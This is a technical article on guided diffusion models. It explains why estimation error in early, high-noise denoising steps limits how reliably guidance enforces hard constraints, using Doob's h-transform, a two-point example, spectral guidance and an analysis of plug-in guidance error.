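# Estimation error in early denoising steps and the limits of constraint enforcement in guided diffusion

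## Diffusion sampling, guidance and constraints

A diffusion model is a generative model that produces new examples resembling its training data. It starts from random noise and removes the noise over many small steps until an image, a molecule, a robot path or a text remains. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) lists images, video, proteins, molecules, physical fields and, increasingly, language among the uses of diffusion models and the closely related flow models. Because training is expensive, developers usually train a model once and reuse it for many tasks (Guo, Tang and Xu, 2026, *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*). Guidance is one way to reuse the pretrained model, or base model, without changing its weights. At each step, the sampler adds a push toward outputs that meet some requirement.

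Applying guidance at every step does not guarantee that the finished sample will satisfy the constraint. In *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, Jaiswal and Farooque (2026) guided the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards greyscale images. The satisfaction rate, the share of finished samples that pass the greyscale test, rose from 7.2% without guidance to 60.0% with it, so two in five images still failed. The same method did far better on small images with simple pixel rules, where at least 95.9% passed at a moderate guidance strength.

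A sampler that steers at every step can still violate the constraint because the correct adjustment depends on the probability that the finished sample will satisfy it. For a realistic model, samplers can only estimate this probability, and in the first steps the sample is nearly all noise, so it provides little information for the estimate.

### From data to noise and back

Training relies on a fixed recipe for destroying data. Take a clean sample x₀, shrink it, and add Gaussian noise ε, an independent normal random number for every coordinate:

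xₜ = √ᾱ x₀ + √(1−ᾱ) ε

The number ᾱ sets the noise level. It is the share of signal variance left, near 1 for an almost clean sample and near 0 for almost pure noise. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, write the same recipe in continuous time as a stochastic differential equation, an equation of motion with a random term:

dx = −½ β(t) x dt + √β(t) dw

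Here β(t) is the rate at which noise is added, dw is a small random increment, and ᾱ equals exp(−∫β). The first term shrinks the sample and the second adds noise. The end point approaches a standard normal distribution whatever x₀ was, so generation can begin from Gaussian noise.

Generation runs the process backwards. A result that Brian Anderson published in 1982 supplies the equation:

dx = [−½ β x − β ∇log pₜ(x)] dt + √β dw̄

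Time now runs from noise to data, and pₜ is the probability density of noisy samples at time t. The only unknown in the reverse equation is the score, ∇log pₜ(x), which points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. A neural network can learn the score without access to pₜ. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) shows that the best possible prediction of the noise ε from xₜ equals the score times −√(1−ᾱ), so a network trained to remove noise from training samples also learns the score. The sampler then follows the reverse equation in finite steps, often between 50 and 1,000.

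Flow matching is the same idea as diffusion in different coordinates. The noisy sample lies on a straight line, xₜ = (1−t) x₀ + t ε, and the network predicts a velocity along this path instead of the noise. Lai and colleagues show that rescaling xₜ and relabelling time converts between the diffusion and flow-matching paths, and that a simple formula converts velocity into score. Many flow papers reverse the direction of time, with noise at t = 0 and data at t = 1, so a step number is ambiguous unless the convention is given, but ᾱ is not. Under either convention, the early steps of generation are the ones at high noise.

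### The clean-sample estimate

A requirement usually concerns the finished sample, and midway through generation the sampler has only xₜ. Tweedie's formula connects the two:

E[x₀ | xₜ] = (xₜ + (1−ᾱ) ∇log pₜ(xₜ)) / √ᾱ

The left side is the clean-sample estimate, the average of all finished samples that could have produced the current noisy state. Computing it takes one network evaluation, which the sampler already needs for the score.

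The estimate is an average of all the clean samples that could have produced xₜ, each weighted by its probability given xₜ. At low noise, one candidate or a cluster of near-identical ones holds nearly all the weight, so the estimate is sharp. At high noise, almost everything in the data remains possible. If the data are pictures of cats, the estimate averages cats facing left and right, in every colour and against every background, into a blur that looks like none of them. As ᾱ approaches 0, the noisy state loses all information about the clean sample and the estimate approaches the mean of the whole data set. More training would not sharpen it, because the mean minimises the expected squared error.

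Burns and Fridovich-Keil also give the formula for the spread of the candidates around this average:

Cov(x₀ | xₜ) = (1−ᾱ)/√ᾱ × J

J is the matrix of derivatives of the clean-sample estimate with respect to xₜ. In principle, the spread can therefore be computed from the model as well as the mean. But a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, which gives J about 39 billion entries, so samplers use either the mean alone or a rough approximation of the spread.

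### Conditioning on a constraint

Let C be the set of finished samples that count as acceptable, for example the molecules that pass a property filter. The constraint probability h is the probability that the current noisy state ends in C if generation goes on unguided:

h(x) = Pr(x₀ ∈ C | xₜ = x)

Bayes' rule gives the density of the noisy states that belong to acceptable samples:

pₜ(x | C) = pₜ(x) h(x) / Pr(x₀ ∈ C)

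Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to x. The denominator does not depend on x and drops out, which leaves

∇log pₜ(x | C) = ∇log pₜ(x) + ∇log h(x)

The score needed to generate only acceptable samples is the base model's score plus ∇log h, which exact guidance adds at every step.

This construction is called Doob's h-transform, after J. L. Doob, who published it in the 1950s as a way to condition a random process on a future event. Guo and colleagues derive it by considering a single move from x to x′. Given that the path will end in C, the probability of that move is its ordinary probability times h(x′)/h(x). Moves that raise the chance of ending in C become more likely, in proportion to the increase. In the limit of very small steps, this reweighting becomes the push ∇log h. Mirafzali and Marinescu treat every conditioning method for diffusion models as an approximation of h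 or ∇log h.

The push also has a form that is easier to picture, which Jaiswal and Farooque derive from Tweedie's formula:

∇log h = √ᾱ/(1−ᾱ) × (E[x₀ | xₜ, x₀ ∈ C] − E[x₀ | xₜ])

The guidance term points from the average of all the candidates to the average of the acceptable ones. Its size is the distance between the two averages multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level and is small when noise is high.

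Exact guidance samples exactly from C only if the score and h are both correct and h describes the process that the sampler actually runs. If the base model's score is slightly off, the probability of success under the model differs from the probability under the real data. The steps must also be small enough to follow the continuous equation, which becomes hard near the end of generation, where the guidance term can grow without limit.

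The starting noise is another source of error. In theory the guided process starts from pₜ(x | C) at the highest noise level, but samplers start from plain Gaussian noise. Jaiswal and Farooque bound the resulting error in the output distribution by √(I/2) / (2 Pr(x₀ ∈ C)), plus a term for the mismatch between Gaussian noise and the true noisy distribution. Here I is the mutual information between a clean sample and its noisiest version, which approaches zero as the noising process gets longer. The first term is 50 times larger for a constraint that 1% of samples meet than for one that half of them meet. This error is fairly benign, however, because the transform conditions on success from whatever state it starts in. If everything else is exact, the path still ends in C, and the wrong start changes only how often each acceptable sample appears.

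Sampling from the intended distribution also requires the guidance term to have weight one. Practitioners often use a larger weight because, when the guidance term is estimated, samples drawn at weight one tend to satisfy the constraint too rarely. Lai and colleagues show that with a larger weight the samples do not, in general, follow the intended distribution, even with a perfect score.

Deterministic samplers need separate treatment. *h-Flow* (2026), a method for editing images with flow models, notes that the h-transform is undefined when the process contains no randomness. The current state then fixes the outcome, so the chance of success along the path is either 0 or 1 and has no useful gradient. Lai and colleagues address this in two ways. For any flow, they construct noisy processes that have the same distribution as the flow at every noise level, and the transform applies to those.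 They also insert the conditional score directly into the deterministic equation. Here h is defined by the noising process, in which each xₜ could have come from many clean samples, so h stays smooth.

### Hard constraints, rewards and measurements

A hard constraint must hold with probability one. Guo and colleagues consider safety-critical systems and physical laws, where no violation is allowed, and stress tests that need samples only of a rare event. Generating freely and discarding the failures also meets such a constraint, but each accepted sample then takes 1/Pr(x₀ ∈ C) runs on average. The number of runs needed is the main argument for guidance when C is rare.

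A soft reward expresses a preference through a function r that scores finished samples. The target distribution is the base distribution multiplied by exp(λr), where λ sets the strength. This makes poor samples rarer without removing them. Suppose 95% of the base model's samples violate a rule, and the reward makes each violating sample e⁵, or about 148, times less likely relative to an acceptable one. A perfect sampler for this target would still violate the rule about 11% of the time. The reward becomes a hard constraint only in the limit of an infinitely strong penalty, so a system that guides on rewards can work as designed and still produce violations.

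Noisy measurements are a third kind of requirement, common in medical imaging. A scanner records y = A(x₀) + noise, where A is a known operation such as a partial Fourier transform, and the task is to generate images consistent with y. The likelihood of y averaged over the candidates, E[p(y | x₀) | xₜ], replaces h. Because the scanner is noisy, some mismatch between A(x₀) and y is expected, and a good sampler reproduces the right range of plausible images. *A framework for conditional diffusion modelling with applications in motif scaffolding* (Didi et al., 2023) starts from the hard equality A(x₀) = y and then relaxes it to noisy observations. *DEFT* (Denker et al., 2024) states that, in the noiseless case, the exact transform returns samples that satisfy the equality.

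Many practical guidance methods were developed for measurement problems and rewards, where a near miss is tolerable. These methods must meet a stricter standard when applied to a hard constraint, because a near miss still violates it.

### Ways to approximate the push

The most direct approach is to train a classifier on noisy states. Developers label clean samples as acceptable or not, add noise to them with the forward process, and train a network to predict the label from xₜ. The network's output estimates h, and the gradient of its logarithm is the guidance push. Jaiswal and Farooque prove that h is the unique optimum even with plain squared-error regression on these yes-or-no labels. Classifier-free guidance needs no separate classifier. Developers train the generative model with and without the condition and use the difference between the two scores, so they need access to training.

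Plug-in guidance needs no training. It scores the clean-sample estimate as if it were the finished sample, as Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS) does, and differentiates the score with respect to xₜ. Lai and colleagues point out that this assumes the possible clean samples cluster tightly around their mean, which fails at high noise. A refinement often called reconstruction guidance models their spread with a Gaussian centered on the estimate.

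Look-ahead runs the model forward from the noisy state to generate finished samples and counts how many land in C. With enough samples, this gives h directly for that model. Burns and Fridovich-Keil judge that it takes too much computation to be practical in high dimensions, because each sample requires running the rest of the generation process.

### A two-point example

The problem can be solved completely when x₀ is a single number, −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the constraint is x₀ = +1. Let a = √ᾱ/(1−ᾱ), which grows from 0 at pure noise to infinity at a clean sample.

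Behind a noisy value x there are two candidates. Comparing the two Gaussian densities centred on +√ᾱ and −√ᾱ shows that +1 is e^(2ax) times as likely as −1. The rest follows by algebra:

- constraint probability: h = (1 + tanh(a·x))/2
- clean-sample estimate: E[x₀ | xₜ = x] = tanh(a·x)
- exact push: ∇log h = 2a(1−h)

The estimate lies strictly between −1 and +1, so x₀ can never equal it. The table shows a noisy value of x = −1, which is on the wrong side, at three noise levels.

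| ᾱ | a | Clean-sample estimate | h | Exact push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (high noise) | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | −0.89 | 0.056 | 2.67 |
| 0.9 (low noise) | 9.49 | −1.00 | 0.000000006 | 19.0 |

At high noise, x = −1 is an ordinary draw of noise and the odds remain close to even. The correct push is 0.11, while the base score there is about 1.0. At low noise, the same value means that the sample has nearly settled on −1, and the correct push is more than 150 times larger. An exactly guided path almost never reaches this low-noise state, which lies over six standard deviations from where such paths are at ᾱ = 0.9, but a path that received poor pushes earlier can easily reach it.

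The base score in this example is (√ᾱ tanh(a·x) − x)/(1−ᾱ). Adding the exact push gives (√ᾱ − x)/(1−ᾱ), which is the score of a model trained only on +1.

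## How much of a constraint is visible at each noise level

In the two-point example, the exact push at ᾱ = 0.01 was about a tenth of the base score. The push is also weak in the early steps for any other data and constraint, because noise erases the differences between acceptable and unacceptable samples. The constraint probability h is then almost the same everywhere, so its gradient is close to zero even when h is estimated perfectly.

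### Why the signal contracts

The share of all data that is acceptable is h̄ = Pr(x₀ ∈ C). Jaiswal and Farooque prove that the average of h over noisy states equals h̄ at every noise level. This holds because adding noise does not change how many samples are acceptable.

They also prove that the variance of h around this average never rises with noise. A noisy state xₜ arises from a less noisy state xₛ by adding more noise, so h at xₜ is the average of h over all the states xₛ that could have led there. Averaging pulls the values together. The law of total variance makes this exact:

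Var[hₛ] = Var[hₜ] + E[Var(hₛ | xₜ)]

The last term cannot be negative, so the variance of hₜ is at most that of hₛ. On clean data, h is either 0 or 1, so its variance is h̄(1−h̄), which is at most 0.25. When no signal remains, h equals h̄ everywhere, so its variance is zero.

The third part of the result is a bound:

Var[h] ≤ √(I/2), where I ≤ (d/2) log(1 + ᾱ m₂ / ((1−ᾱ) d))

Here I is the mutual information between x₀ and xₜ, d is the number of coordinates, and m₂ is the average squared length of a clean sample. As ᾱ approaches 0, the logarithm goes to 0, and so does the variance, whatever the constraint is.

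In the two-point example at ᾱ = 0.01, h = (1 + tanh(a·x))/2, where a = 0.10 and x has variance 1. Since tanh(a·x) is close to a·x for small arguments, the variance of h is about a²/4, or 0.0025, compared with 0.25 without noise. The bound gives I ≤ 0.005 and a variance of at most 0.05, about twenty times the actual value. Most of this gap arises because the proof replaces the squared deviation of h with its absolute deviation, which averages 0.04 here.

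The bound is even looser in high dimensions. A probability can have a variance of at most 0.25, and for an image of 3,072 numbers with a mean square of 1, the bound falls below that only when ᾱ is under about 0.00008. The theorem therefore shows that the signal vanishes, but the noise level at which it vanishes has to be measured.

A separate bound limits the push itself, which is proportional to the distance between the average acceptable candidate and the average of all candidates. Neither average can lie outside the region that the data span, so the distance is at most D, the largest distance between any two data points:

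‖∇log h‖ ≤ √ᾱ · D / (1−ᾱ)

For the two-point data, D is 2, and the bound at ᾱ = 0.01 is 0.20. The exact push approaches this limit as x moves further to the left. For images of 28 by 28 pixels with values between −1 and 1, D is at most 56. With the usual 1,000-step schedule, generation starts at ᾱ ≈ 0.00004, where the push can be no longer than 0.36. The base score there has a typical length of 28, so correct guidance is at most about 1.3% of it. The bound does not depend on h̄, so it also holds for a constraint that only one sample in a million meets.

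### Measurements on images

Jaiswal and Farooque measured the contraction on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, with the constraint that the image shows a 3. Step numbers in their model rise with noise, so generation starts at step 1,000 and counts down. From step 100 (ᾱ ≈ 0.90) to step 900 (ᾱ ≈ 0.0003), the variance of h fell 492-fold and the mean length of the guidance term fell from 2.32 to 0.225.

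These figures come from a network trained to estimate h, so they could reflect a network that does badly on noisy images. Another of their experiments makes that unlikely, because it estimates h by running the generative model. They took 50 test images, half of them 3s, added noise to each, and ran the unguided model 1,000 times from every noisy state. From step 100, 50% of the runs ended in a 3, the same share as in the original images. The share fell to 46% from step 300, 23% from step 500, 12% from step 700 and 11% from step 900. Starting from pure noise, the same model produces a 3 in 10.8% of runs, so at step 700 starting from images that were half 3s raised the share by about one percentage point.

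The trained network's predictions are consistent with this. At step 50, it gave 89% of noisy test images less than a 1% chance of being a 3. From step 700 upward, it gave every image at least a 1% chance, so a sampler at that noise level cannot rule out a 3.

The signal fades faster for some constraints than for others. Jaiswal and Farooque trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, to predict from a noisy image whether the clean image passes a simple pixel test. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with ᾱ computed from the usual schedule.

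| Test on the clean image | ᾱ ≈ 1 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0.00004 | Always guessing the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half brighter than bottom half | 98.4 | 97.4 | 90.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 75.5 |
| Many edges | 95.7 | 91.4 | 82.1 | 74.3 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Low colour saturation | 96.6 | 90.6 | 80.8 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Enough red pixels | 96.7 | 88.5 | 77.5 | 72.6 | 72.5 | 73.2 |

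At ᾱ ≈ 0.003, every classifier is within 1.3 points of a constant guess. At ᾱ ≈ 0.08, the brightness classifier is 15 points above that baseline, while the red-pixel classifier is only 4 points above it. This is probably because brightness is an average over hundreds of pixels, in which independent noise largely cancels, whereas the red-pixel test depends on individual pixel values. The average size of the guidance term also peaks earlier in generation for brightness (near step 700) than for red pixels (near step 500). In both cases, it starts at about a quarter of its peak.

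Raw accuracy can hide the loss when few images satisfy the constraint. For the greyscale constraint on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the estimator was still 94.7% accurate at step 900. But only 6.1% of the training images were grey, so an estimator that always output "not grey" would be about 93.9% accurate.

The variance of h also shows how much perfect guidance could achieve in the early steps. Exact guidance weights each noisy state by h/h̄, so the average of h over guided states is E[h²]/h̄, which equals

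h̄ + Var[h]/h̄

This is the satisfaction rate that would result if guidance were exact down to a given noise level and then stopped. In the red-pixel test, 27.1% of test images pass and the variance of the learned h at step 900 is 0.0003, so exact guidance over the first hundred steps would raise the satisfaction rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

### Which features survive the noise

Moreira, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Guidance for Flexible and Efficient Control of Diffusion Models*, explain why constraints fade at different rates. They study the operator T that turns a function of the clean sample into its best estimate from the noisy one:

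(T f)(xₜ) = E[f(x₀) | xₜ]

The constraint probability h is T applied to the function that equals 1 on C and 0 elsewhere. Because T is linear, it has a singular value decomposition, as a matrix does. The decomposition pairs uncorrelated features ψₖ of the clean data with features φₖ of the noisy state, so that T ψₖ = σₖ φₖ, where the singular value σₖ is between 0 and 1. If ψₖ has variance 1, its best estimate from the noisy state has variance σₖ², so σₖ² is the share of the feature's variance that survives the noise. The constant function always has σ = 1, so the mean of h is the same at every noise level. Every other singular value goes to 0 as ᾱ goes to 0.

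Jaiswal and Farooque connect this spectrum to their own result:

Var[h] = Σ σₖ² cₖ²

The sum leaves out the constant function, and cₖ measures how strongly the constraint depends on feature k. A constraint is visible at a given noise level to the extent that it depends on features that survive that noise. The two-point data have only one feature, x₀ itself. At ᾱ = 0.01 about 1% of its variance survives, and 1% of 0.25 is the 0.0025 found above.

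For Gaussian data the share that survives along each principal direction has a closed form:

σ² = ᾱρ / (ᾱρ + 1 − ᾱ)

Here ρ is the variance of the data in that direction. At ᾱ = 0.01, a direction with variance 40 keeps 29% of its variance, one with variance 1 keeps 1%, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 0.01%. In photographs, coarse patterns such as overall brightness have large variances and fine texture has small ones, so texture disappears first as noise is added and returns last during generation.

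Real data have no such formula, so Moreira and colleagues train a network to find the features. They add noise to the same clean image twice, independently, and train the network to give matching outputs for the two copies. Only features that survive the noise can match. The outputs must also be uncorrelated and have variance 1, which stops the network from returning a constant. The best achievable score is the sum of the K largest values of σ², excluding the constant. On a 20-dimensional Gaussian, where the correct values are known, the learned values were within 0.06 of the correct ones.

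Training the features requires no labels. To guide towards a new constraint, the method evaluates the constraint on a reference set of clean images, multiplies each value by each feature, and averages the products over the set. These averages give the coefficients for a weighted sum of K features that approximates h, and the sampler follows the gradient of the sum's logarithm. This requires differentiating only the small feature network, so a step on CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs, takes 21.7 milliseconds, compared with 19.2 without guidance and 81.2 with TFG, a method that differentiates through the generative model.

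Dropping the features beyond K has little effect at high noise, where few features remain anyway. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose steeply between 8 and 128 features and then levelled off. However, the truncated sum can fall below zero where the true h is small, so it is not always a valid probability. The push divides the gradient by this estimate, so a negative estimate reverses the push, and this can happen in the states that most need correcting.

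The learned spectrum shows at which steps guidance has a usable signal. On CIFAR-10 the singular values drop from near 1 to near 0 around step 400, and on CelebA-HQ around step 700. On the usual schedule these steps correspond to ᾱ ≈ 0.19 and ᾱ ≈ 0.007. Jaiswal and Farooque retrained the CIFAR-10 network and found a similar decline, though it came somewhat later for the strongest features. The 16 largest singular values averaged 0.91 between steps 300 and 400, 0.56 between steps 500 and 600, and 0.05 from step 800.

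Moreira and colleagues then applied guidance only within 100 steps of a chosen centre, and moved that centre along the schedule. Accuracy was highest when the window covered the drop in the spectrum. At higher noise the features carry too little information to guide the sample, and at lower noise the sample is already largely determined.

Over the full schedule, Spectral Guidance produced the requested CIFAR-10 class 89.4% of the time, while six methods that need no training, including DPS, scored between 32.2% and 52.0%. These six methods rely on the clean-sample estimate or a variant of it, and Moreira and colleagues suggest that they do badly on CIFAR-10 because the features vanish so early in the noising process. The results on faces, where features survive to higher noise, fit this explanation. Spectral Guidance reached 91.5% for combinations of gender and age and 88.3% for gender and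 hair colour, while the best of the other methods reached 75.2% and 76.0%. The ImageNet results fit less well, with 41.6% for Spectral Guidance and 40.9% for the best of the other methods.

The 37-point gap on CIFAR-10 can't be attributed to plug-in error alone, because Spectral Guidance used a network trained on noisy images and the training set's labels, while its competitors used a ready-made classifier for clean images. A classifier trained on noisy images for the specific task did better than Spectral Guidance at equal image quality. Spectral Guidance also suits broad properties better than exact ones. Filling in half of a 256-by-256 colour image imposes 98,304 separate requirements, far more than 512 features can express.

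### When a sample commits to a class

Physicists and mathematicians had already studied the same transition, asking when a sample's class becomes fixed. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analysed the two-point data used here. At high noise, the drift of the unguided process pulls every path back towards 0, midway between the two points. At ᾱ = √2 − 1, about 0.41, the midpoint becomes unstable and paths begin to fall towards −1 or +1. The process largely undoes random displacements that occur well before this moment and amplifies those that occur around it. The same happens to guidance, so a small early push mostly fades, whether it is right or wrong.

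Trained image models behave similarly. Raya and Ambrogioni skipped the first part of generation and started from plain Gaussian noise at later and later steps. Image quality stayed roughly level up to a threshold and then worsened sharply. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) notes that the late start works when the starting Gaussian has a suitable mean and covariance. With such a start and only ten steps, the standard sampler's Fréchet Inception Distance on CIFAR-10 improved from 43.35 to 28.77. This metric measures the distance between a whole set of generated images and a set of real ones, so it would barely change if one rare kind of image appeared more or less often.

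Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, tested commitment directly. They stopped generation at some noise level, copied the state, and let the two copies finish with independent noise. At high noise the copies landed in the same one of two classes half the time, as chance would have it, and at low noise they always did. This experiment measures the variance of h. From a state with class probability h, the copies agree with probability h² + (1−h)², and for two equally common classes the average of this is

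½ + 2 Var[h]

In their Gaussian model, the transition, which they call speciation, occurs where the copies agree about 77.5% of the time. This corresponds to a variance of 0.14, which is 55% of the variance on clean data. For the two-point data at ᾱ = 0.41, the variance is 44% of its clean-data value. A sample's class is therefore decided at about the noise level where half of the class signal is visible.

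Biroli and colleagues also give a rule that predicts this level from the data. Speciation occurs near ᾱ = 1/Λ, where Λ is the variance of the data along the main direction of variation. In the Gaussian formula above, this is the level at which that direction keeps about half its variance. The rule gives ᾱ ≈ 0.13 for their MNIST images, 0.06 for CIFAR-10 and 0.017 for the larger images of the LSUN dataset. The results of the copying experiment on trained models agreed well with these predictions.

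Coarse features are easier to detect through noise in larger images because they cover more pixels. For ImageNet photographs of pandas and seashores, doubling the width and height raised Λ from 3.05 to 12.11, which moves commitment from ᾱ ≈ 0.33 to ᾱ ≈ 0.08. The Spectral Guidance experiments show a difference in the same direction between small CIFAR-10 images and large CelebA-HQ faces.

With two classes, denoising has only one feature to settle, but most data have many layers of features. In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) proved that for mixtures of well-separated clusters, denoising settles each feature within its own range of noise levels. Their test adds noise to a sample and then removes it. With a moderate amount of noise, a brown cat comes back as a cat, but perhaps not a brown one. With more noise, it can come back as any image. The edges of each range depend on the logarithm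 of the distances between clusters. When clusters nest inside larger clusters, denoising settles the large cluster first and then the smaller ones within it. The proofs assume a perfect score and continuous time, so these ranges are for an ideal sampler.

A constraint on a detail, such as a rule about a small object in a picture, has almost no visible signal until late in generation, when the scene is already set. If few images of that scene satisfy the constraint, guidance has to steer the sample to one of them or change the scene while noise is low.

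The pattern extends beyond single images. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same transition, under the same criterion, in models of discrete rather than continuous data. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that when a model generates two linked kinds of data together, the transition splits, so that what the two have in common settles at a different noise level from what sets them apart.

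### How a weak push still reaches the constraint set

Exact guidance handles all of this because its push grows when a path drifts into a region where success is unlikely. The push ∇log h equals ∇h/h, and h is small in such a region, so dividing by it makes the push large. This is why the push in the two-point example reached 19 at ᾱ = 0.9 and x = −1, although h is almost flat there. Jaiswal and Farooque found the same pattern across 250 guided CIFAR-10 samples. At each of four noise levels, samples with a lower estimated h tended to receive larger pushes, with rank correlations between −0.60 and −0.998.

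In the two-point example, h̄ + Var[h]/h̄ gives the average chance that a path under exact guidance would end at +1 if guidance stopped at that noise level. This chance starts at 50% and is still only 50.5% at ᾱ = 0.01. It rises to 72% at ᾱ = 0.41, 99.8% at ᾱ = 0.9 and 100% at the end. Paths also rarely reach states where success without further guidance is very unlikely. Under exact guidance the average of 1/h never rises, so a path that starts at h₀ has a chance of at most ε/h₀ of ever falling to h = ε. If h₀ is 50%, at most 2% of paths ever fall to h = 1%.

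Jaiswal and Farooque confirmed that exact guidance reaches C using a mixture of eight Gaussians in the plane with a half-plane constraint, for which they could compute h exactly. All 2,000 guided samples ended in C, compared with 38.6% of unguided samples.

A correct sampler should therefore push only weakly in the early steps, and this does not harm the guarantee. The guarantee fails when the later pushes are missing or too small. If guidance in the two-point example stops at ᾱ = 0.41, 28% of paths end at −1, even though every push up to that point was exact. If the sampler caps the push at 5, a path near −1 at ᾱ = 0.9 receives about a quarter of the required 19, and the base model's pull towards −1 keeps growing as the noise falls. If an estimate of h levels off at 0.001 where the true value is 0.000000006, it has no slope there and gives no push.

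## Error from guiding on the average clean sample

A sampler without a trained estimate of h must approximate the exact push, and the most common shortcut is plug-in guidance. This method scores the average of the candidates, which generally gives a different result from averaging their scores. The resulting push can be ten times too large in the early steps and nearly zero later, when a path needs correcting.

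### How Diffusion Posterior Sampling works

Chung, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems*, introduced the best-known form of plug-in guidance, usually shortened to DPS. They designed it for measurements y = A(x₀) + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². In place of the average likelihood, E[p(y | x₀) | xₜ], DPS uses the likelihood at the average candidate, p(y | x̂₀), where x̂₀ is the clean-sample estimate. Each step then runs as follows:

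1. Evaluate the network at xₜ to get the score.
2. Compute x̂₀ from the score with Tweedie's formula.
3. Take an ordinary denoising step, which mixes xₜ and x̂₀ in proportions set by the noise schedule and adds a little fresh noise.
4. Apply A to x̂₀ and compute the misfit ‖y − A(x̂₀)‖².
5. Differentiate the misfit with respect to xₜ, which means backpropagating through the network.
6. Multiply this gradient by a step size and subtract it from the result of the denoising step.

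The method accepts any differentiable A, so a single base model can serve many tasks.

For Gaussian noise, the likelihood fixes the weight on the gradient of the squared misfit ‖y − A(x̂₀)‖² at 1/(2σ²). Chung and colleagues write 1/σ², which is twice as large, but in practice they use a tuned constant ζ divided by the current misfit ‖y − A(x̂₀)‖. Burns and Fridovich-Keil show that this amounts to replacing the Gaussian noise model with a Laplace one, whose density is proportional to exp(−2ζ‖y − A(x₀)‖). The weight no longer depends on how accurate the measurement is, and users have to tune ζ again for each task.

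### The Jensen gap and its bound

The Jensen gap is the difference between the two likelihoods, E[p(y | x₀) | xₜ] and p(y | x̂₀). Chung and colleagues bound it by

J ≤ d/√(2πσ²) · e^(−1/(2σ²)) · ‖∇A‖ · m₁

Here m₁ is the average distance of the candidates from their mean, E[‖x₀ − x̂₀‖ | xₜ], and ‖∇A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a small change in x₀. The remaining factors, in which d is the number of dimensions, are meant to be the steepest slope of the Gaussian density. The measurement of a candidate at distance r from the mean differs from the mean's measurement by at most ‖∇A‖·r, so its likelihood differs by at most ‖∇A‖·r times the slope. Averaging over the candidates gives the bound. Only m₁ changes with the noise level. At high noise it is about as large as the spread of the data, and it falls to 0 for a clean sample.

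This argument is sound, but the printed slope is wrong when σ is small. A one-dimensional Gaussian density is steepest at distance σ from its centre, where the slope is e^(−1/2)/(σ²√(2π)). This slope grows without limit as σ shrinks, while the printed factor goes to 0. In the two-point example with y = +1 and σ² = 0.1, the printed bound at ᾱ = 0.01 and x = 0 is 0.0085, but the actual gap is 0.62. The corrected slope gives a bound of 2.4, which holds but is loose.

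Burns and Fridovich-Keil make two further objections. The theorem does not identify when the bound is small, and it covers the likelihood, whereas the sampler follows the gradient of the likelihood's logarithm. Because this push divides by the likelihood, a tiny error in the likelihood can become a large error in the push. At ᾱ = 0.9 and x = −0.95 in the two-point example, both likelihoods are almost zero and differ by only about 0.00000002, but the exact push is about 17 and the plug-in push is about 0.00001.

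The link between likelihood error and error in the finished samples is also indirect, as Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems*. They prove that DPS is stable for linear measurements, in the sense that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions for the noiseless measurement y* and for y is at most a constant times ‖y* − y‖². A small measurement error therefore changes the output distribution only a little. The bound does not show that the distribution is correct, since a sampler that ignored the measurement would satisfy it with a constant of zero.

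### Why a linear measurement is not enough

A linear A does not make plug-in guidance exact, contrary to a common belief. The average of a function equals the function of the average for every distribution only if the function is affine (a constant plus a linear term). The function being averaged here is the likelihood, exp(−‖y − Ax₀‖²/(2σ²)), which is not affine in x₀ even when A is a matrix.

Even the simplest possible case shows the error. Suppose the data are a single standard normal number and y measures it directly. The candidates behind xₜ = x then have mean √ᾱ x and variance 1−ᾱ, and the two pushes are

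- exact: √ᾱ (y − √ᾱ x) / (σ² + 1 − ᾱ)
- plug-in: √ᾱ (y − √ᾱ x) / σ²

The plug-in formula leaves out the variance of the candidates. With σ² = 0.1, its push is 10.9 times too large at ᾱ = 0.01 and twice too large at ᾱ = 0.9. With a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.05, a common setting in image experiments, it is 397 times too large at ᾱ = 0.01. This helps explain why practitioners drop the theoretical weight and tune the step size instead.

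Plug-in guidance is exact when the scoring function is affine. On the two-point data, (1 + x₀)/2 equals 1 at +1 and 0 at −1. Inserting the clean-sample estimate gives (1 + tanh(a·x))/2, which is the constraint probability h. A step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x₀ = 0 has the same values at both data points, but its plug-in gradient is zero wherever it exists. The guidance therefore depends on how the scoring function behaves between the data points, where no finished sample lies. For a hard constraint, whose natural score is a step function, developers have to choose a smooth substitute, and their choice changes the guidance.

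### Too strong early, too weak late

In the two-point example with y = +1 and σ² = 0.1, x₀ = −1 is e²⁰ (about 500 million) times less likely than x₀ = +1 to produce this measurement, so the measurement is almost equivalent to the constraint x₀ = +1. The plug-in push, with the correct Gaussian weight, is a(1 − x̂₀²)(1 − x̂₀)/σ².

| ᾱ | x | Clean-sample estimate | Exact push | Plug-in push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
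| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.89 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| 0.9 | −0.95 | −1.00 | 17 | 0.00001 |

In the first row, the estimate is 0 because half of the candidates are at +1 and half at −1. Plug-in guidance treats the 0 as a prediction that misses the measurement by more than three standard deviations, so it pushes the state strongly. But half of the candidates fit the measurement perfectly, so the state needs only a slight push.

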